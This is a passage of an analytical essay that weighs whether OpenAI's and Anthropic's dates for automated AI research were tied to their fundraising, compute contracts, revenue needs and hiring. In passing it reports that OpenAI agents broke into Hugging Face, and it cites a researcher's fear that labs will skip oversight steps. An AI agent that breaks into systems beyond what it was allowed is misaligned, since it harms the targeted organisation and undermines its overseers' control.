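| 29 September 2026 | Reports that OpenAI wants at least $30 billion | Research intern claim, 23 days earlier |
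| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | None nearby |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI receives a first $11 billion | Second *Research acceleration* report, 12 days later |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic prices its shares | None nearby; OpenAI's report came out the same day |

### How many coincidences would chance produce?

If a critic treats an announcement as suspicious when it comes within 14 days before or after a financing event, each event makes 29 days suspicious. Twelve events in a year, spaced so that their windows didn't overlap, would cover 348 of the 365 days, or 95%, so almost anything a company published would count as suspicious if it raised money this often.

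The twelve events in the table were bunched together, so their windows covered less than that. From 28 October 2025 to 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the windows covered 53% to 67% of the days, depending on when in the month the loosely dated events happened. Leaving aside Clark's personal forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic made six dated announcements about automated research in that period. Five fell inside a window, all but OpenAI's research intern claim of 6 September. If the companies had picked their days at random, the chance of five or more falling inside a window would have been between 14% and 36%.

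A fairer test matches each company's announcements only with its own fundraising. The windows for OpenAI's six fundraising events cover about 41% of the days, and Anthropic's cover between 33% and 40%. Four of the six announcements fall inside a window, and chance would produce at least that many between 16% and 19% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they take a pattern seriously. Even these figures overstate the evidence for a link, because the calendar starts on 28 October 2025, a day when an announcement was already known to coincide with fundraising.

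The critic can also improve the score by adding events after seeing the announcements. For example, OpenAI's 6 September claim looks suspicious only if the list includes Altman's statement five days later that OpenAI would delay its share sale. In a fair test, the critic would choose the events and the width of the window in advance.

This evidence doesn't rule out that companies announce nearer dates when they are raising money, because six announcements are too few to reveal anything but a very strong pattern. Even a strong pattern could arise without companies choosing dates to attract investors, since better models give a company both something to report and a good moment to raise money.

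### What would be better evidence?

Stronger evidence would be a date that moves when a company's need for money changes but its technical evidence doesn't. For example, an AI company might say 2028 while it was short of cash, then say 2031 after closing a large funding round, with no disappointing result in between. A lawsuit might also reveal the forecast a company used to plan its own staffing, which investors could compare with the one they heard the same week. A company could remove much of the suspicion by publishing the same measures on a fixed day each quarter, whether or not it was selling shares.

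OpenAI's statements allow a crude version of this test, and the first change in wording counts against the critics' theory. On the day in June when it announced its draft filing, OpenAI dropped the automated researcher from what it expected by March 2028. A company trying to talk up its shares should have done the opposite. OpenAI restored the automated researcher in September, after its finance chief had told staff to expect a listing in 2027. By then it was close to asking private investors for money, so the September wording fits the theory better than the June wording does. But some reports in June, including Daily Sabah's, overstated OpenAI's claim, and investors who followed the news may have believed them.

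OpenAI's largest funding round also fits poorly with the critics' theory. The company raised $122 billion between the October and June announcements without announcing a new date. Critics could reply that the October dates were only a few months old and still helping to attract investors. That is possible, but a theory is hard to test if both a new date and the absence of one count as evidence for it.

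Anthropic's behaviour in December 2025 is a clearer counterexample. While the company was preparing its share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a New York Times conference that nobody knew how quickly AI's economic value would grow. Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble* reports that he called it unwise to assume that Anthropic's tenfold annual growth would continue, and that he planned on the lower end of expectations. He still had a commercial interest in sounding cautious, because prudence can also attract investors. He was contrasting Anthropic with unnamed competitors that he accused of "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks), and listeners took him to mean OpenAI.

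The two companies also differ in how badly they need money. Anthropic has spent little of what it raised, while OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Of the two, only OpenAI has named a target month for an automated researcher, which fits the financing theory. But this comparison covers only two companies, and Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 is about as bold as anything from OpenAI.

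### OpenAI's delayed share sale

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 looks like the change in financing needs that a good test requires. Altman announced it in an interview on 11 September. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said concerns about AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that OpenAI had to be free to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

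Since June, OpenAI had been leaning towards delaying its IPO, partly for ordinary commercial reasons. In its 8 June announcement, reproduced in Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, OpenAI warned that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. Later that month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was inclined to wait until 2027. A main consideration was that shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had soared after its IPO and then fallen quickly. In August, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told employees that the company "will be a public company in 2027" and called the IPO "another fundraise".

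Altman's explanation may still be sincere, because safety concerns had grown since June. Agents from OpenAI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly three days before the interview. But if a company was already inclined to make a decision for other reasons, that decision is weak evidence of what it will give up for safety.

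The delay was not a costly signal, because it did not cut OpenAI off from new money. On 29 September, the day Altman repeated that OpenAI wouldn't go public until it could make "confident safety decisions", Bloomberg reported that the company wanted at least $30 billion from private investors. It sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI hoped to secure these investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale in mid-November. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to impress investors, though they were now private rather than public. Private investors may also hear forecasts that the public doesn't, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI gives everyone the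 same date.

OpenAI raised the private money on worse terms than it had wanted. It received about $11 billion by 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and reduced its target for the whole round to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Nairametrics attributes the cut to growing doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. OpenAI had reaffirmed its March 2028 date only weeks earlier, but this evidently didn't settle those doubts.

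Anthropic's price moved just as much. In early November, investors considering its IPO were discussing a value of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд*. When it began pitching the shares on 10 November, Anthropic (2026) expected to sell them at $70 to $78 each. WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold at $83, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, even though the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. Neither company had changed its announced dates for automated research in the meantime. Any effect of a date on the price would be very hard to find among swings this large.

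Buyers also had nearer-term numbers to consider. The valuation hinged on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to a Reuters headline carried in Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. At $1.5 trillion, buyers were paying between seven and eight times that revenue. Believing in automated research could make the forecast easier to accept, but so could Anthropic's rapid growth up to then.

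### "Pre-IPO marketing"

The best-known accusation comes from Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype. In the June 2026 AFP report that Daily Sabah carried, he called OpenAI and Anthropic's talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". This gives little support to the claim that either company named early dates to please investors, because Marcus was criticizing the slowdown talk, not the dates, and thought the companies were trying to win over the public. He was also giving his impression, and the main evidence for it is the timing, which could be a coincidence.

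Judge thinks that a company selling shares has to convince shareholders that its market is large enough to justify the price, and lenders that it can stop burning cash. It can promise shareholders the revenue by talking about replacing workers. Warning of catastrophe gives it a respectable reason to spend less on ever-larger models without admitting that further improvements might not pay. He finds it revealing that Altman and Musk, whose companies had long rejected demands for a pause, immediately backed Amodei's September call to slow down. He thinks the warnings could serve the companies' financial interests even if they are sincere.

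This makes his argument stronger than a charge of lying, but it also limits what it can prove. Judge explains how the companies could benefit from such statements, but he doesn't show that they would have said anything different without the benefit. If his account of the lenders is right, companies calling for a slowdown should start to restrain their spending. Anthropic hasn't obviously done so. By thezvi's reading of the S-1, the company will need more computing capacity than it has committed to buy, and it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

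Mafinyani (2026), in *Too dangerous to release, too valuable to question*, claims that warnings have already raised a company's valuation, citing Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic's valuation in private share trading passed $1 trillion soon afterwards, up from $380 billion at its February funding round. Mafinyani writes that "nothing changed, except the number", but Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.58 billion in all of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. That growth could have raised the valuation without any announcement, and Mafinyani offers no way to separate the two effects.

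One reply to these critics is that warnings of catastrophe are unlikely to help a company sell shares. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) made this case in September, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. The article argued that no bank preparing a large share sale wants such headlines, and that companies spend money to suppress them. This argument is convincing for Hubinger's remarks, which he made on social media in response to a colleague's resignation, but less so for *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic prepared at length and published when it chose.

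Investors may also hear a warning as good news. They can't prevent human extinction, and a loss on their shares wouldn't matter to them if it happened. But the warning also implies that the technology will soon be extremely powerful, which is a reason to buy. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* argues that such a statement does a company no harm when it lists, and gets people talking about the offering. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.76 trillion after it had told them that AI could pose existential risks. The shares then fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, but the warning is unlikely to be the cause because it had already been published in October.

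A call to slow down is harder to explain as salesmanship. If a slowdown postponed Anthropic's profits by a year, they would lose about 9% of their present value at Damodaran's discount rate, or 20% at a rate of 25%. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* notes that Anthropic would slow or pause only if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions and outsiders could verify it. Investors can reasonably expect that nobody will take up this offer, so it puts much less profit at risk than an unconditional one would. An agreement might even help the leading companies by letting them all spend less on the race. The offer is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though stronger than a warning with no call for anyone to change their plans.

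Alberto is very critical of both companies but thinks their leaders probably do believe that superintelligence will arrive by 2027. He argues that they are hurrying to sell shares because the story that human-level AI is almost here "has a fleeting shelf life". If he is right, the leaders already believed in a near date when they decided to sell, and their forecasts influenced the timing of the fundraising rather than the reverse.

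Anthropic's founders had little to gain from a high share price that lasted only a few days. Each of the seven planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the IPO and keep more than $18 billion, so the value of over 98% of their holdings will depend on what investors believe later. The company, by contrast, sold about $79 billion of new shares at $83 each, and it keeps that money even if automated research arrives years late.

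## Do the announced dates justify the spending on data centres?

Anthropic and OpenAI have to order computing capacity a year or two before they can use it, so they have to guess whether their future revenue will pay for it. Anyone who lends money for a data centre, or buys shares in the AI company that will rent it, needs a reason to expect enough demand for that capacity.

Existing products provide only part of the reason to spend so much on data centres. People can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, and coding agents, which use far more computing, still need engineers to direct them. An automated AI researcher would remove that limit. Good AI scientists are scarce, and a company can't get ten times as many by offering ten times the pay. If software could do their work, the company could run as many copies as its data centres had room for, and use more computing itself than any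 of its customers.

OpenAI linked its dates to spending on data centres when it first announced them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Altman called large-scale computing unavoidable if AI systems were to contribute to scientific progress and not just help with routine tasks. He wanted to eventually add a gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, every week.

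Anthropic made a similar argument to investors in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO roadshow video* (Willison, 2026) transcribes a passage in which co-founder Tom Brown explained "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train the same model with less computing. With a multiplier of four, a company can train a model that used to need 100 units with 25, or keep using 100 units and train a model that would once have needed 400. Brown said Claude would eventually find such multipliers "entirely by itself". That would make each processor more valuable, but it could also leave data centres with unused capacity, because a company that can train its model on a quarter of the processors might rent only that many. Brown's argument depends on better models being valuable enough that Anthropic keeps using all 100 units.

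Research agents currently use very little computing compared with these plans. Willison describes a chart in OpenAI's September report that shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August. If 5,000 researchers spent that much every day, they would spend $1.1 billion a year, while OpenAI's latest plan averages about $171 billion a year. The $600 probably excludes the experiments that the agents launch, but filling much of the planned capacity would still require more agents than people could supervise individually.

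Anthropic is already the main user of the computing it buys. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. But the money to pay its suppliers has to come from customers who buy the resulting models, or from investors who expect that customers will.

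### What the companies plan to spend

OpenAI has revised its spending total several times. The $1.4 trillion figure from October 2025 was for roughly 30 gigawatts, and Altman said in November that it would be spread over about eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported an increase to $750 billion in July. A company presentation from the same month put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That figure includes infrastructure as well as computing, so part of the rise may be due to a change of definition.

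In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year to September 2027 and that payments extend to 2045. EconoTimes reports that about half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 (*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

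| Date | Company | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | About $1.4 trillion | About eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | About $600 billion | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press report | OpenAI | $750 billion | 2026–2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, company presentation | OpenAI | About $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |
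| November 2026 | Anthropic | $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion | October 2026–December 2030 | $106 billion |

Anthropic's figures describe signed agreements, while OpenAI's describe plans, which are easier to change. If March 2028 were the main justification for OpenAI's plans, its planned spending should have changed with its forecast for that date. In February, OpenAI gave investors a much lower yearly figure but kept the date. In June it weakened its forecast for March 2028, yet by July it had raised the total by 43%. Hess attributes the July increase to intense competition for computing power, which seems a better explanation than any change in the forecast.

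### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Without further growth, the $70.7 billion due for computing in the following year would take all of that revenue. In the third quarter, computing took 58% of revenue and the company came close to breaking even. To keep computing at that share, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. It would reach that by growing 25% a quarter. According to Asianet Newsable, revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third.

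From October 2027 to the end of 2030, a period of three and a quarter years, the contracts cost an average of $117 billion a year. At the same 58% share, Anthropic would need about $202 billion of revenue a year:

$$\frac{451.6 - 70.7}{3.25} \approx 117, \qquad \frac{117}{0.58} \approx 202.$$

The middle of that period is the spring of 2029, so revenue would have to triple in a little under three years, growing about 49% a year. That is demanding for a company of this size, but revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Anthropic could conceivably manage it by selling better coding agents that still need people to direct them. It therefore doesn't need an automated AI researcher to pay for the contracts it has signed so far, though it might need one to pay for the next ones.

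OpenAI needs faster growth. The July presentation projected that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects $105 billion in 2027, after which revenue would need to grow 49% a year to reach the 2030 figure. Even if all this revenue arrived on time, OpenAI expected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, so it would need outside money for years.

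### If automation comes two years late

If all of OpenAI's growth after 2027 depended on automated research, and that growth started two years late, revenue would stay at $105 billion in 2028 and 2029 and reach about $157 billion in 2030. OpenAI would take in about $374 billion less over those three years than if revenue had grown steadily to $350 billion by 2030. If it spent as planned, its cash shortfall through 2030 would rise from $278 billion to about $650 billion. This is a pessimistic case, because OpenAI would still sell other products and could cut its planned spending. If only half the growth depended on automation, the lost revenue would be about half as large.

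Anthropic could survive a harsher test, in which its revenue stayed flat for two years from September 2026. It would owe about $188 billion for computing and, if other cash costs didn't change, about $45 billion for everything else. Revenue would bring in $136 billion, leaving it just under $100 billion short. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The November share sale and a private placement brought in about $105 billion more. It would still have roughly $140 billion in September 2028, though it would be losing money quickly.

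The contracts also leave some room to adjust. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic can end its SpaceXAI agreement, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in early 2027. The large cloud contracts are stricter. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic could therefore pay later if construction is delayed, but it would still owe the money on schedule if only automation is late.

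A deliberate slowdown would have much the same effect as late automation. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing AI development could give safety research "an extra year or two", as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he promised to pace the training of new models for "as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The contracts make this promise expensive but not impossible to keep. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply, so it could serve them with processors reserved for training.

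### Why Amodei didn't buy more

In an interview on 13 February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on why Anthropic hadn't ordered far more computing power if he expected AI to match the best human scientists within a few years. Amodei thought it about as likely as not that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. He was much less sure how soon after that customers would pay for it. He thought the delay might be a year or two, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

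Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing for then, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue were only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion.

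Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could put the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei replied that extra computing for research has diminishing returns. Raising research's share of a company's computing from 50% to 70% multiplies the research computing by only 1.4, which makes the next model slightly better.

Economists have a standard model for this kind of decision, called the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. In a simplified example, Amodei supposed that $100 billion of computing, half of it used for research, supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of capacity then earns $1.50 if there is enough demand. If there isn't, the company can only use it for extra research, which is worth some amount v, in dollars. The most profitable order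 is the one for which the chance of ending up with spare capacity is

$$p = \frac{1.5 - 1}{1.5 - v}.$$

If spare computing is worthless (v = 0), p is one third, so the company should order less than it expects to need. If the research done with spare computing is worth 60 cents per dollar of computing, p rises to 56%, and the company should order slightly more than the middle of its forecast. If that research is worth a full dollar, the company should buy all the computing it can get.

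Patel is in effect arguing that somebody who believes in automated research should put v close to 1. Amodei's argument about diminishing returns supports a lower value. That argument is less convincing if each extra processor can act as another researcher, though even a large research staff eventually runs short of good ideas. Amodei's argument about bankruptcy is stronger. The formula assumes that the company survives its mistakes, but income from research that pays off in 2030 can't cover a bill due in 2028. A forecaster who gives even odds to a date therefore shouldn't sign contracts that would bankrupt him if it slips by a year.

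Anthropic's next moves fit this explanation. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, a factor of 4.8. Quarterly revenue grew by a factor of 5.7 over the same six months. Anthropic was apparently ordering more as sales came in, which is what a company unsure about future revenue would do.

Anthropic's caution about buying computing also cost it money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company rented $5 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. This helped to turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Losing a few billion dollars at most was still a smaller risk than buying too much computing, which could have destroyed the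 company.

The purchases don't show which date Amodei believes. Patel pointed out that the same caution would make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei answered "That's just not my view", and predicted that revenue would reach the trillions before 2030.

### Who loses if the date is wrong?

Anthropic's contracts aren't clearly a costly signal that it believes in a near date, because strong demand for ordinary coding agents would justify them too. How it divides its computing capacity is slightly better evidence. It devoted about two thirds of its computing spending to research and other internal work while it was short of capacity for paying customers, which meant giving up sales. But some of that research went into the next ordinary model, which Anthropic needs to keep its customers.

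Spending is also weaker evidence when other companies would bear the losses. Suppliers now finance some of their own sales. According to InterCapital, Amazon committed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply hardware that should cost more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, so in effect AMD is selling some of its chips for shares. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares in the private placement.

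Broadcom has taken on more of the risk. In October 2026 a group of lenders agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, if Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the equipment, and Broadcom covers any shortfall if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom's total liability could reach about $43 billion.

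Under a separate agreement, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom at 9% interest to help pay its leases. If it misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Anthropic would face this penalty for late revenue but not for missing an announced date, so the loan terms are little evidence of when research will be automated.

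Supplier finance can make demand look more independent than it is. Companies that Nvidia has backed, including OpenAI, may provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. A chip maker's shares and orders both benefit when people believe automation is near, so its investment is weaker support for a date than the same sum from a pension fund. Still, suppliers know a lot about orders and can lose money. They also cover only a small part of the spending. Broadcom, Google and Amazon may provide $77 billion of finance between them, by the figures in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which is less than 9% of Anthropic's commitments.

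Altman has warned suppliers against expecting too much. According to Fakti.bg, he said several chip makers were planning around the same orders from a few AI companies, and that there were limits to how quickly anyone could build data centres. He wouldn't have said this if he cared only about making demand look unlimited.

### The "backstop" dispute

A government guarantee would move still more of the risk away from AI companies and their lenders. On 5 November 2025, eight days after OpenAI announced its dates, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow money for AI chips. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote later that day that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop and that the word had made her point unclear. The next day, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a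 federal bailout for AI.

Altman then wrote that OpenAI didn't have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies from bad decisions. He defended the $1.4 trillion mostly by pointing to sales, which he expected to pass an annual rate of $20 billion by the end of 2025 and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.

Friar's remark isn't evidence that OpenAI doubted its dates, since a government guarantee makes borrowing cheaper for a confident company too. But a guarantee would have made the spending even less informative about the dates, because lenders whom the government had promised to repay would have little reason to ask whether an automated researcher could arrive by March 2028.

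### Investors' doubts in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, many investors had become less willing to fund data centres based on expected demand. Shares in IREN, which rents out computing for AI, fell 42% in a month after its net debt grew from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, announced that it had "secured all the funding we need" for that contract, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets*. VietnamPlus' *OpenAI huy động được 11 tỷ USD* reports that OpenAI tried to reassure towns near its sites by promising financial guarantees so that residents wouldn't have to pay if it cancelled a project.

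Asianet Newsable reported that investors who wanted a lower price for Anthropic's shares cited unsettled markets, portfolios already too full of AI, and political opposition to data centres. They also wondered how soon companies such as Amazon and Meta would show profits from AI. These worries mostly concerned the next year or two. No investor in that account objected that automated research might arrive later than the companies had said, perhaps because few had been relying on the dates.

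Some investors still backed AI companies. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, although American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor whom Moran quotes, thought the market was moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" and would start to judge companies by what they achieved with that compute.

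## How do the dates help with hiring, customers and press attention?

AI companies need people who know how to train models in their data centres, but few people have that experience, and most of them already work for a competitor. An announced date gives these people two reasons to move. If automated research is near, shares in the company that achieves it should soon be worth far more. And if AI systems will do most of the research by 2028, a researcher who waits until then may have little left to contribute.

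An announced date can help a company hire by raising the value that candidates place on its shares. Suppose Meta offers a researcher $10 million in cash and listed shares, while a private AI company offers $4 million of its own shares. She thinks the private shares will quadruple in value if an automated AI researcher arrives by 2028 and keep their present value if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability of that arrival is p, the private offer is worth $4(1 + 3p) million to her, which matches Meta's offer when p is 50%. Each additional ten percentage points adds $1.2 million to the offer's value to her, at no cost to the company.

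Those sums are small by the standards of 2025. That June, Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior hires could expect packages of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported in July that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years.

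Amodei said that summer that many of Anthropic's staff had turned Meta down, and he credited their belief in the company's mission. But staying also paid well. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so stock that an employee held throughout probably rose to well over ten times its value, even after dilution by new shares. Shares granted to more recent recruits at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion were worth three to four times as much at the November offer price. We therefore can't tell from the refusals whether people stayed for the mission or for the shares.

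The size of the offers is documented, but that announced dates helped win recruits is an inference. Testing it would require comparing how many candidates accepted OpenAI's offers before and after October 2025, and only OpenAI has those records.

### Can a company mislead researchers about their own field?

Researchers should be harder to fool than investors. They read the technical papers, use the models every day and have friends at rival companies. If a recruiter exaggerates, a new employee will probably find out within months, and may leave and tell others.

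On the other hand, a candidate can't see a company's unreleased models before joining. She also loses less than an investor by believing a false date, because she has still had a well-paid job at a leading company, while the investor can lose the money. Experts can also badly misjudge a competitor's progress. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers wrongly believed for several days that a mathematician at Anthropic had solved a famous problem.

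The companies may also attract people who already expect automation soon. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation thread, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the risks. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. A near date gives someone who believes that a reason to join, even if the shares never rise.

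The same beliefs can also drive staff away. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees must stay for six months before any of their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep), so he left with no stock.

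This is a costly signal, because someone who privately thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to stay another two months. It is much better evidence than a promise that required no sacrifice, such as the one made by Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes him as saying he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and he may well mean it.

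Coxon's sacrifice is better evidence that the people he worked with were sincere than that any particular date is right. He gave no month for an automated coder or researcher. He expected extremely capable systems before 2030 and kept saying so after giving up his stake in Anthropic's valuation, so that stake can't explain his view. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, and he could gain from his own alarming statements if such statements really do make AI companies look more valuable. He also chose to work at both companies, so his beliefs may not be typical of researchers elsewhere.

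The resignation also shows that pressure to meet a near date can drive staff away. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected competition to make companies "skip steps in the oversight process". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped to justify moving faster. Hubinger, the alignment lead mentioned earlier, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). We can't tell from one resignation how many candidates such warnings put off, and some safety researchers may join Anthropic because of them.

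### The 80% figure as an advertisement

When Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, companies choosing a coding tool learn that demanding engineers rely on it. This is probably more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, because Anthropic would damage its own products by using a tool that didn't work. But Anthropic's engineers know Claude unusually well and don't pay the market price for it, so a bank with older software and a limited budget may get much less from it.

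Anthropic and OpenAI would have reasons to track such figures even if they sold no coding tools. According to The Information, OpenAI concentrated on coding partly to automate research, since better coding could help its models run experiments. It is therefore only an inference that anyone at Anthropic chose the 80% figure to promote Claude Code.

Claude's 80% share of the code probably doesn't mean that Anthropic needs only a fifth as many programmers, though a customer could easily read it that way. Code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024. If people wrote 20% of the new total, they wrote 1.6 times as much as a typical engineer merged in 2024. If Claude's share was 90%, they wrote 0.8 times as much. The calculation is rough because the share and the eightfold rise may not cover exactly the same code, but it suggests that most of Claude's code added to what people were already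 writing rather than replacing it.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show whether the extra code became software that anyone used. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, 2026).

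A simple model shows how the first two numbers can fit together. Suppose writing code is a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times faster while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then increase by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

The 180% rise in activity would lead to a 30% rise in releases if it meant that programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and coding made up about 36% of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and getting it to users. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would then raise releases by only 56%. An automated coder could speed up the reviewing and testing too, so these results are weak evidence of what one would achieve.

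Faster coding can also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He and colleagues, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain soon faded, while their code remained more complex and kept triggering more warnings from automated quality checks. Those projects used weaker models than those on sale in late 2026, so current agents may do better. A customer would still learn more from a vendor's figures for working features and repairs than from the share of its code written by AI.

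Promising an automated coder can also lose a vendor sales. A bank that expects one in eighteen months has a reason not to sign a three-year contract for a tool that still needs supervision. Vendors can reduce this problem by charging by usage or including future models in the contract.

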